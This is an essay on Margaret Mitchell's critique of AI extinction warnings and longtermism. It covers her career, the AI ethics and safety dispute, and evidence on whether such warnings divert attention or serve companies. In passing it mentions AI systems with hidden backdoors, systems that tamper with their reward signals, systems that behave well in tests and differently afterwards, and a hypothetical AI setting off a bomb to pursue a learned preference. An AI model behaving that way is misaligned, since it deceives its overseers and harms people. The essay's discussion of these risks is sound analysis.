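# Margaret Mitchell's critique of longtermism and the existential-risk framing of AI

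## Margaret Mitchell's work and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist who works on the ethics of machine learning. She founded Google's Ethical AI team, led it with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru until Google dismissed her in 2021, and is now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that supplies AI models and datasets for anyone to download. (Melanie Mitchell, who studies complexity and also writes about AI, is someone else.)

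In 2023, two public appeals brought the risk of human extinction from AI into the headlines. A letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a one-sentence statement in May ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Mitchell argues that warnings of extinction draw attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, such as those police arrest after a mistaken face-recognition match (the diversion claim). She also argues that the warnings benefit the companies that build AI and concentrate power in them (the power claim). Both claims belong to a dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety research communities that began several years before the appeals.

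### From assistive technology to Hugging Face

Mitchell earned a master's degree in computational linguistics at the University of Washington and a doctorate in computer science at Aberdeen. According to the GoldLab Foundation, she was at Oregon Health & Science University from 2005 to 2012, where she used language processing to detect neurological disorders and developed communication tools for people who do not speak. She went on to Microsoft Research and then to Google. She told Tech Brew in *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021) that she had started in 2004 by trying to bring AI closer to human behaviour, and had slowly moved from asking what the technology could do to asking what was best for the people using it.

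Her practical answer to that question was the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes which uses suit the model and how well it performs under different conditions, so that a hospital or bank can see where it is likely to fail before relying on it. In October 2021, Mitchell told Tech Brew that Facebook, Salesforce, Nvidia and OpenAI had all begun to use model cards or something similar.

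*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that made her team famous, applied the same concern to large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. It asked whether such models could be too big. Between 2019 and 2021 the largest had grown from 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.6 trillion. The paper cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. It asked why people in the Maldives should bear the climate damage from English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi. It also argued that even a huge sample of the web is skewed. The training text for the model GPT-2 came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A filter that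 removed any page containing one of about 400 "bad words" also removed writing by and for LGBTQ people. Models trained on such text repeat its stereotypes even after society has moved on, a danger the paper called "value-lock". Datasets also grow too large for anyone to document afterwards ("documentation debt"), so the paper advised teams to collect only what they had the budget to document. It described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, while readers supply the meaning themselves and trust the result.

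That last claim was about the models of 2021. The arguments about energy, web data and documentation do not depend on it, and would apply equally to a model that understood what it wrote. Most of the harms the paper describes affect identifiable people. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", a transparent pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. Bender (2022) names Mitchell among her collaborators in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. By the time the paper appeared in March 2021, neither of the team's leaders still worked at Google. Gebru said the company had fired her during a dispute with managers over publishing the paper, after she raised questions about its treatment of Black employees. Google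 insisted that she had resigned, as Fortune (2021) reported.

In January Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate email. She had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination and harassment, according to a source cited in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). On 19 February Google dismissed her, citing multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". In Twitter posts quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had set off "a domino effect of trauma" for the team, and that she believed Google was increasingly punishing them for it. The two accounts can both be true, since Google described what she did with files and she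 described why the company had turned on her team. If the source was right, both accounts stem from the same search. Google did not release the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's exit, so outsiders have little to judge by.

She joined Hugging Face that August, when it had about 60 staff, and took charge of data governance for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and companies building a language model with more attention to ethics. Tech Brew asked whether making large models widely available might speed up the harms she had warned of. She replied that she saw a chance to shape how people built them. She called herself "very tech-positive", and in the same answer said she was interested in slowing technology down and regulating it. Over the next five years she hoped to work on a right of contestation, which would let people object when a company trains a model on their words. In 2026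 the *Keynotes* page of RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, still listed her as a researcher and chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A person can believe that AI poses a large existential risk without being a longtermist, or the reverse, because the size of the risk depends on facts about the world and longtermism is a position in ethics. People often conflate the two, and many who worry about extinction from AI are longtermists.

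Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can still have good reason to be alarmed about AI. If she thinks, to take an illustrative figure, that there is a one per cent chance of AI killing everyone within the next ten years, her expected toll among the roughly eight billion people now alive is 80 million deaths, about the population of Germany. A longtermist would also count all the generations that would then never exist, which makes the loss far greater but doesn't change the probability. A longtermist who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can sensibly work on something else. Longtermism and existential risk are most closely linked in the second half of the definition of existential risk, because the permanence of a disaster that leaves people alive matters most to those who care about later generations.

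How soon powerful AI might arrive also matters to this dispute. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposes no longer calling the risks from such AI "long-term". If the shorter estimates are roughly right, most of the people at risk are already alive.

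According to the glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), safety researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. The glossary loosely defines longtermism as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person today. This is a weaker view than the one defined above, since many people would accept equal moral weight but still doubt that anyone knows how to help people a thousand years from now.

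Even a good argument against longtermism does not answer the fear that AI could cause human extinction within decades. To show that warnings of extinction are misplaced, a critic has to argue about how likely extinction is or what effects the warnings have. Mitchell's claims about diversion and power are both about the warnings' effects.

### Two communities that seldom meet

AI ethics researchers mainly study bias, surveillance, labour, consent and accountability, while AI safety researchers mainly study loss of control and catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, as companies began using AI systems, although their roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering are much older.

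*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two fields publish, using 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. The ethics papers cover racial disparity, face recognition, the treatment of workers and whether people can appeal against automated decisions. Topics in the safety papers include catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors, and systems that improve themselves or tamper with their own reward signals. Ethics researchers involve the people affected, audit systems for bias and study institutions, while safety researchers look inside models to find the mechanisms behind their behaviour and monitor the reasoning that models write out. Both fields are concerned with transparency, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and,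 above all, how to get human values into a machine.

The two communities' funding is harder to compare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it comes from different sources, but they did not do the fieldwork needed to measure the difference. Bristow and colleagues record ethics researchers' complaint that funding flows towards existential risk, and cite *Politico*'s 2023 reporting on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. They add that some on the safety side dispute that any imbalance exists. Industry pays for some of the work in both communities. Google employed Mitchell's ethics team, and OpenAI employed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to work on safety.

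Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the ethics and safety papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 set out to reject the other field's framing, and ethics papers did so at more than four times the rate of safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). However, a language model sorted the papers, and its agreement with the two researchers' own reading was modest until they reviewed the disputed cases alongside the model's reasons, which may have biased them towards its answers. The study also counts an ethics paper as rejecting the safety field's framing if it argues that a focus on future threats obscures present harms, so making that argument raises the ethics total.

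Research collaborations show the same gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

### The hostility and the names

Aaronson once believed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. By November 2022 he had learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström, a mathematician who has followed both fields for more than a decade, thinks the joke exaggerates but has too much truth in it. In his account, the main cause is competition, real or imagined, for attention and resources. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he had expected them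 from both sides. The safety researchers he talked to almost never minded the ethicists' work and resented only being told to stop talking about extinction. He also complains that ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

Häggström says he sympathizes with the safety side, and his evidence is his own reading and conversations. The paper counts are consistent with his impression, subject to the reservation about categories. But a demand for silence is only one form of hostility. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers have had their concerns dismissed from the other side as "pet issues" or as a fight over status, and that some have lost their careers for raising them, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety. Researchers who feel ignored have more reason to complain about who gets attention, so the asymmetry Häggström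 noticed does not show who is at fault.

Emily Bender, the linguist who was first author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, rejected the word "schism" in a July 2023 post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism is a split in a body that was once whole, and the history supports her objection. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. They also quote a harsher line from the post, to the effect that AI will probably not hurt the elites until it has hurt everybody else. Mitchell co-wrote the earlier Stochastic Parrots paper with Bender, but that does not show that she shares this view. *Mind the Gap!* was still using the word "schism" in December 2025.

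Bristow and colleagues also criticize the other labels. They object to calling bias and discrimination "near term" because these problems will persist for the foreseeable future, and because the phrase makes those who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long term" flatters the other side, and may be false if uncontrolled AI does serious damage within a decade. "Safety" is misleading when it covers only extinction, since a biased policing tool also threatens the safety of the person it singles out. "Ethics" is misleading because longtermism is itself a view in moral philosophy. The first version of their paper, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), stated more bluntly that some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists.

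Bristow and colleagues find four real differences behind the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Safety researchers also tend to consider everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two groups come from different academic cultures, and ethics researchers have more faith that developers can do something about the problems they study.

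Mitchell's subjects and methods belong to AI ethics. Model cards, consent over data and the right to contest its use are standard concerns of that field, and her best-known paper appeared at one of its two main conferences. But she fits the stereotype of an AI ethicist badly. She described her life's work to Tech Brew as "aligning to humans", which is close to how safety researchers describe theirs, and *TIME* put her in a third camp in 2023. In 2025 she co-wrote a paper against building fully autonomous agents, a subject safety researchers have long worked on. She also does not object to thinking about the future as such. The Stochastic Parrots paper raised concerns about the Maldives in 2100, and on her X profile she describes her aim as shaping AI towards long-term positive goals.

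## Whether extinction warnings divert attention from present harms

Mitchell argued in 2023 that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. She was responding to two appeals from that spring, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the pause letter, which was a call to pause training of any AI system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

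The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

### What Mitchell said, alone and with others

The pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Mitchell objected to the letter within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She thought the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She added that "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege that some people don't have.

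On 31 March she also signed a joint reply with her three listed co-authors on the paper. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought that alarm about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They wrote that such hypothetical risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the ..." of systems already in use. The harms they named were worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear particular clothing, and workers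 traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

Gebru and colleagues went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the current harms. The letter warned that AI could flood the internet with "propaganda and untruth", as Reuters reported, and it proposed watermarks, which they welcomed, as a remedy for synthetic media. Their complaint about the letter's emphasis is stronger, because its main demand concerned future systems and would have left every deployed system running.

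The joint reply contains little about longtermism as a moral view. Its four signatories associated the institute with a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonize space and create trillions of digital people. Some longtermists find that future attractive, but a person can reject it and still think that the interests of future generations matter a great deal. A representative of the institute also publicly denied that the institute was longtermist. Mitchell signed the reply and so shares responsibility for its sentence about a dangerous ideology, but she did not use the word "longtermism" in her comments to Reuters or in the notes she prepared for Congress that July.

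Mitchell does not say that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms in her quoted remarks in a column about longtermism. Olson (2023), in *Don't Go Down That AI Longtermism Rabbit Hole*, a Bloomberg opinion piece, argued that the arithmetic of longtermism leads people to neglect present suffering and erodes their empathy. She then quoted Mitchell as saying that humanity had "evolved by developing empathy for our common man" and that emotional attachment helps societies flourish. Olson made the link to longtermism, and Mitchell's remarks about empathy are compatible with caring about the distant future.

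In the same column, Mitchell said she would love to know what people mean by existential risk, since someone in prison because of face recognition could reasonably be described as undergoing it. She called the idea that existential harm "isn't already here" "sort of silly". Ethics researchers often use the term in this wider sense, but her remarks don't answer people who mean human extinction, because a wrongful imprisonment, however unjust, isn't evidence about whether AI might kill everyone.

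In the same interview, she told Olson that she went into AI ethics after realizing in 2015 that a model trained to find the colours of a sunset beautiful might set off a bomb to produce similar colours. Safety researchers would recognize this worry. Her remedy was to look at what the system learns from its training data. She also thought that fixing present problems, for instance by making data more representative, could protect people against some of the catastrophic ones. So in 2023 she did not dismiss every future danger, but she disagreed about where to start.

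### What she asked Congress to attend to

Mitchell gave her fullest account of the alternative in *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (2023), her notes for a discussion with House Democrats on 26 July 2023. She wrote that safe and ethical AI depends on work that is "rather dry and boring". In her view, developers should state their goals before they start, including goals for the people who will use the system later. They should measure and curate the training data to control what the system learns. They should test the system in the settings where people will foreseeably use it, and find out which groups it serves badly. They should also document their decisions throughout and publish the record, partly because people do better work when others will look at it.

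She told the legislators that anticipating risks takes foresight, which some people have more of than others, and that companies are wrong to call it impossible. Judging present or future harms and their seriousness takes life experience, she said, and people whom society and technology have already harmed are often the best placed to recognize the next danger. She also suggested starting from rights that nobody should violate and building systems to respect them, so that developers would not have to fit values onto a finished model.

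Foresight and life experience can reveal different dangers. Someone who has lost a job to a biased screening program may see the flaw in its successor before the engineers do, but nobody has life experience of extinction, so anyone who relies mainly on experience will tend to miss dangers without precedent. Foresight can address such dangers, and Mitchell used it herself when she warned of systems that could manipulate people in ways tailored to each of them and "deployed to billions". In July 2023 that warning was at least partly a forecast. If forecasts of mass manipulation deserve a hearing in Congress, a forecast of lost control cannot be dismissed merely because it is a forecast. Critics have to argue that it is a bad forecast, or that listening to it takes too much attention from present harms.

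### When attention to one risk costs another

The claim that extinction warnings divert attention means that with fewer warnings, present harms would get more of some resource, such as public concern, news coverage, legislators' time, money or researchers. People can become more worried about extinction and present harms at the same time, but a committee that spends an hour on one has less time for the other.

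Suppose a legislative committee plans to spend ten hearing days on AI, all of them on present harms such as biased hiring software and mistaken arrests. Witnesses then persuade it to spend four days on extinction. If the total stays at ten, present harms lose four days. If the warnings also persuade the committee to take five days from another subject, such as telephone regulation, present harms get eleven days out of fifteen, one more than planned. If the committee finds only two extra days, present harms get eight days out of twelve, two fewer than planned, even though AI as a whole receives more attention.

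Some days address both extinction and present harms. A hearing on whether outsiders may test a company's models could help people worried about discrimination as well as people worried about loss of control. If the warnings add A days, extinction takes up E days, and S of those E days also address present harms, the number of days for present harms changes by A − E + S. In the first case, where the warnings add no days and extinction takes up four, two shared days would reduce the loss from four days to two.

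Extinction warnings are most likely to divert attention from present harms when total attention is fixed, as in the last weeks of a legislative session or at a two-day summit. Over several years the total can grow, because a legislature can create new committees and a foundation can enlarge its budget. Critics and defenders of the warnings often overlook this difference and talk as if attention were always fixed or always able to grow.

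Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the diversion claim as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The first premise is that extinction talk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion, lets companies frame that discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. On the first effect, they found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the rise in investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, some of it could go towards solving current problems.

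That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the timing as proof, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The critic they quote is Melanie Mitchell, not Margaret, and they say they are reconstructing a general line of thought without attributing it to particular people.

### Public concern

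The best test so far concerns what the public worries about. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

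They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

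As expected, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had displaced concern about immediate harms.

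One result did fit Mitchell's critique. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. It had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement rather than one per category, but a real and sizeable effect should still have been partly visible. Across all groups in the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them.

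The experiments therefore count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or misinformation. They provide much less evidence about attention in Mitchell's sense, because someone can rate two dangers nine out of ten and then call her representative about only one. Participants also read five items in one sitting, and months of frightening coverage might have a different effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as having shown that the diversion claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because none of the experiments observed editors, legislators, funders or researchers making choices.

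Google searches are rougher evidence on the same question. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than before it. With general interest in AI held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of about 0.3 in searches about copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics". Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are limited evidence because they come from a simple causal model that leaves out much of what drives searches. Still, they fit badly with the claim that fear of extinction draws attention away from all other concerns about AI.

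### News, legislation and money

The amount of news space is closer to fixed than the amount people can worry. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks.

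Extinction clearly did not dominate the news. It may still have displaced some stories, since the ranking shows only how much coverage each subject received, not how much it would have received otherwise. The researchers also lost most of their intended articles to paywalls and dead links. Environmental risk ranked last, which gives Mitchell's side some support because energy use and emissions were among the main concerns in the Stochastic Parrots paper, but nothing in the data suggests that extinction stories displaced coverage of them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage with the research literature and found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible social harms such as misinformation. If extinction gets too much attention, the problem may therefore be worse outside newspapers.

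Her claim is most plausible in legislatures and at summits. Olson gives an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that his "biggest nightmare" was the displacement of millions of workers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that jobs would get better and that his own greatest fear was AI causing "significant harm to the world". In Olson's telling, the senators seemed to go along with this. One exchange proves little about a legislature, but this one shows how talk of a vague catastrophe can move a conversation away from a specific complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought catastrophic risks less likely but would not rule them out.

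Government action later in 2023 is mixed evidence. President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that extinction fears shift "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. In Britain, however, three of the four roundtables on risk at the November AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers argued that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes get comparable political effort, but otherwise the summit is a good example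 of the diversion Mitchell feared.

Groups working on present harms kept receiving money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three, almost quadrupling the annual rate. Its support for DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these figures could not have shown a gradual change in funders' priorities. They also leave out government budgets and what companies spend on their own ethics teams, which matters in Mitchell's case because her own team was inside Google.

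None of these tests covers researchers. A graduate student who goes into AI safety might otherwise have studied discrimination or gone into physics or finance. The separation between the two fields' papers and collaborations cannot show which, because any diversion would happen before the student published.

All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and critics still claim that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. A new count of hearing days, witnesses and bills would test her complaint and Mitchell's better than another survey would.

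### Replies from people who fear extinction

Defenders of the two appeals have mostly answered that the concerns can coexist. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" when he released the extinction statement, and urged governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. These replies show that the people behind the warnings did not ask anyone to ignore present harms, but not that a busy government will attend to both, since even sincere campaigning for one cause can use up the time available for another.

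A second reply concerns the size of the stakes. Hendrycks also told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. *Big bang, low bar* was written partly against a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. It defends the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a day of hearings lowered the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, it would save an expected 80 of the eight billion people now alive, and few hearings on any subject save as many.

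The weak point in that calculation is the figure of one in a hundred million, because nobody can measure such a small effect and a badly informed hearing might raise the risk. High stakes are a good reason to investigate a danger but a much poorer guide to which hearing to hold, because that choice also depends on what the hearing can achieve. A committee that bans an unreliable face-recognition system can be fairly sure of sparing some people a wrongful arrest. The principle is still a sufficient reason to reject the *Nature* editorial's stronger demand that people stop talking about extinction altogether, since calling a risk hypothetical is not enough to justify silence about it.

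The third reply is that the joint statement was wrong to tie the fear of extinction to longtermism, since extinction within a few decades would kill the same immigrants, artists and badly paid workers whom Gebru and colleagues wanted to hear from. Concern for these people is therefore a reason to ask how likely extinction is. Almost any time spent on the risk will seem wasted to someone who thinks the probability negligible, while most other uses of that time will seem strange to someone who puts it at ten per cent. Much of the quarrel about distraction is a disagreement about this probability, and in her 2023 statements Mitchell gave no estimate of it and argued little about it.

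She could give a good answer by building on her remark to Olson that fixing present problems can also guard against some catastrophic ones. Rules on data, testing and documentation help people wronged by biased systems, and they also give outsiders a way to check dangerous models. She could say that legislators with limited time should begin with measures that serve both purposes, and should be wary of witnesses who describe a distant disaster but oppose any rule that would bind them now. This argument doesn't require extinction to be impossible. It is close to the view of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, whose *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that artificial general intelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing.

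The overlap is only partial. A well-documented dataset may help explain why a model misjudges dark-skinned faces, but it would not necessarily show that a model behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. It also would not stop a competent group from using a sound model to design a weapon. Some dangers need separate work, such as containment and tests for deception, and because time is limited, that work has to take time from something else.

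## Whether extinction warnings and the goal of general AI serve the companies

Mitchell also objects that talk of extinction strengthens the companies building AI, whether or not it takes attention from anything else. The best-known statement of this objection is a summary of her view by a journalist, Perrigo, in *Margaret Mitchell*, a 2023 *TIME* profile. Perrigo placed her in a camp that thinks AI "is not as powerful as many people claim". On this view, talk of AI hastening the end of the world "actually (if perversely) helps the companies promoting it". Perrigo did not explain how it helps them.

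### How a warning could help a company

The fullest version of the argument is that extinction warnings make a company's products look powerful, and then make the company look like the natural guardian of a technology too dangerous for anyone else. On this view, the warnings eventually lead to rules that large firms with secret models can meet but small firms and those with open models cannot.

Only the beginning of this argument has a source in Mitchell's own work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which she wrote with fifteen co-authors, argues that interested parties project utopian or dystopian traits onto artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in ways that support their calls for more power and resources". AGI is a contested term that usually means AI matching or exceeding people across most tasks. The steps about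 guardians and rules are a reconstruction from other critics' arguments.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings work as advertising whether or not the speakers intend it. He reasons that anyone who believes AI can wipe out civilization will also believe it can handle some work emails. He thinks a danger can be both real and profitable, and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both aiming for a trillion-dollar stock-market listing.

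He gives no evidence that fear brings in customers, though, and his own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI suggests otherwise. He found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so the advertisers evidently don't expect warnings of extinction to sell subscriptions. Such warnings may impress investors more, but nobody has measured that either.

### Whose values

In her 2023 interview with TIME, Mitchell was angrier about the culture of AI companies than about their warnings. She said their thinking was insular and disproportionately excluded women and people of colour, so none of their directions was well informed by "a diversity of human values". She welcomed their stated aim of aligning AI with human values, but thought they pursued it in an "oversimplified mathematical way", without understanding value pluralism, the idea that people hold many worthwhile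 values that do not reduce to one scale.

Suppose a company pays 100 people to choose between two answers to a woman who asks whether to give up her job to look after her father. Sixty prefer the answer that favours her career, and forty prefer the one that favours her father. If the company trains its model to give the more popular answer, every woman who asks this will get the first one, although forty raters thought it worse. If the raters all come from one country or profession, the company may never learn that people disagree.

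This complaint is weaker against work to prevent extinction, because almost every system of values condemns killing everyone. It applies more strongly to decisions about how much risk to accept for better medicine or faster growth, since a few executives now make much of that choice for everyone else. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, raised a related objection on safety grounds when he accused the developers of superintelligence of "gambling with our lives".

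### The case against AGI as a goal

The AGI paper discusses who should choose the goals of AI research, and argues that the field should stop organizing itself around a single goal. It describes six traps that make good goals hard to choose. None of them began with AGI, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People fall into what the paper calls an "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Vague terms also "supercharge" bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that has no fixed meaning. The paper's example is a study that treated a model's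 ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers presume "value-neutrality" when they treat a judgement about which abilities are worth having as purely technical, as in some mathematical definitions of universal intelligence.

A "goal lottery" occurs when people adopt a goal with too little merit because of money, fashion or luck. Researchers pursue top scores on popular benchmarks because their reputations depend on them, even where the scores poorly predict how a model performs in use. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. Finally, "normalized exclusion" keeps affected communities, other disciplines and anyone without vast computing power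 from helping to choose goals.

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms and pursue many goals by many routes. Most computing power might otherwise go to a single goal. It also recommends that users, data annotators, experts from other fields and the people affected help choose those goals.

One objection is that AGI would be a good goal if researchers defined it better, and some have tried. One proposal ranks systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, and considers the risks at each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still reject AGI as the field's guiding goal, because people often adopt it out of a wish for one unifying vision, and because the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must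 have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting people.

That goal is at least as vague as AGI. People with opposite ideas of what benefits human beings could share the phrase for decades without noticing, which is exactly the illusion of consensus. The paper suggests that democratic deliberation could settle such disagreements, but it could also settle what counts as AGI. The evidence that talk of AGI makes the traps worse is also thin, because the paper gives examples but doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Neither objection undermines the recommendation to be specific, which also applies to the paper's own alternative.

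### An ill-defined goal and real capabilities

In a June 2025 interview for the Financial Times, *Margaret Mitchell* (2025), Mitchell called AGI "just vibes and snake oil". She argued that technologists can present whatever they build as progress towards AGI because neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a clear definition. According to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*, she added that "the placebo effect works relatively well". She also warned of a "massive rift" between those who profit from AI and the workers who lose income as their creative work goes into training data.

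Her phrase combines two premises, either of which could be true without the other. "Vibes" suggests that AGI has no definite meaning. "Snake oil" suggests that AI is weaker than its sellers claim, which is also what Perrigo took her to think in 2023.

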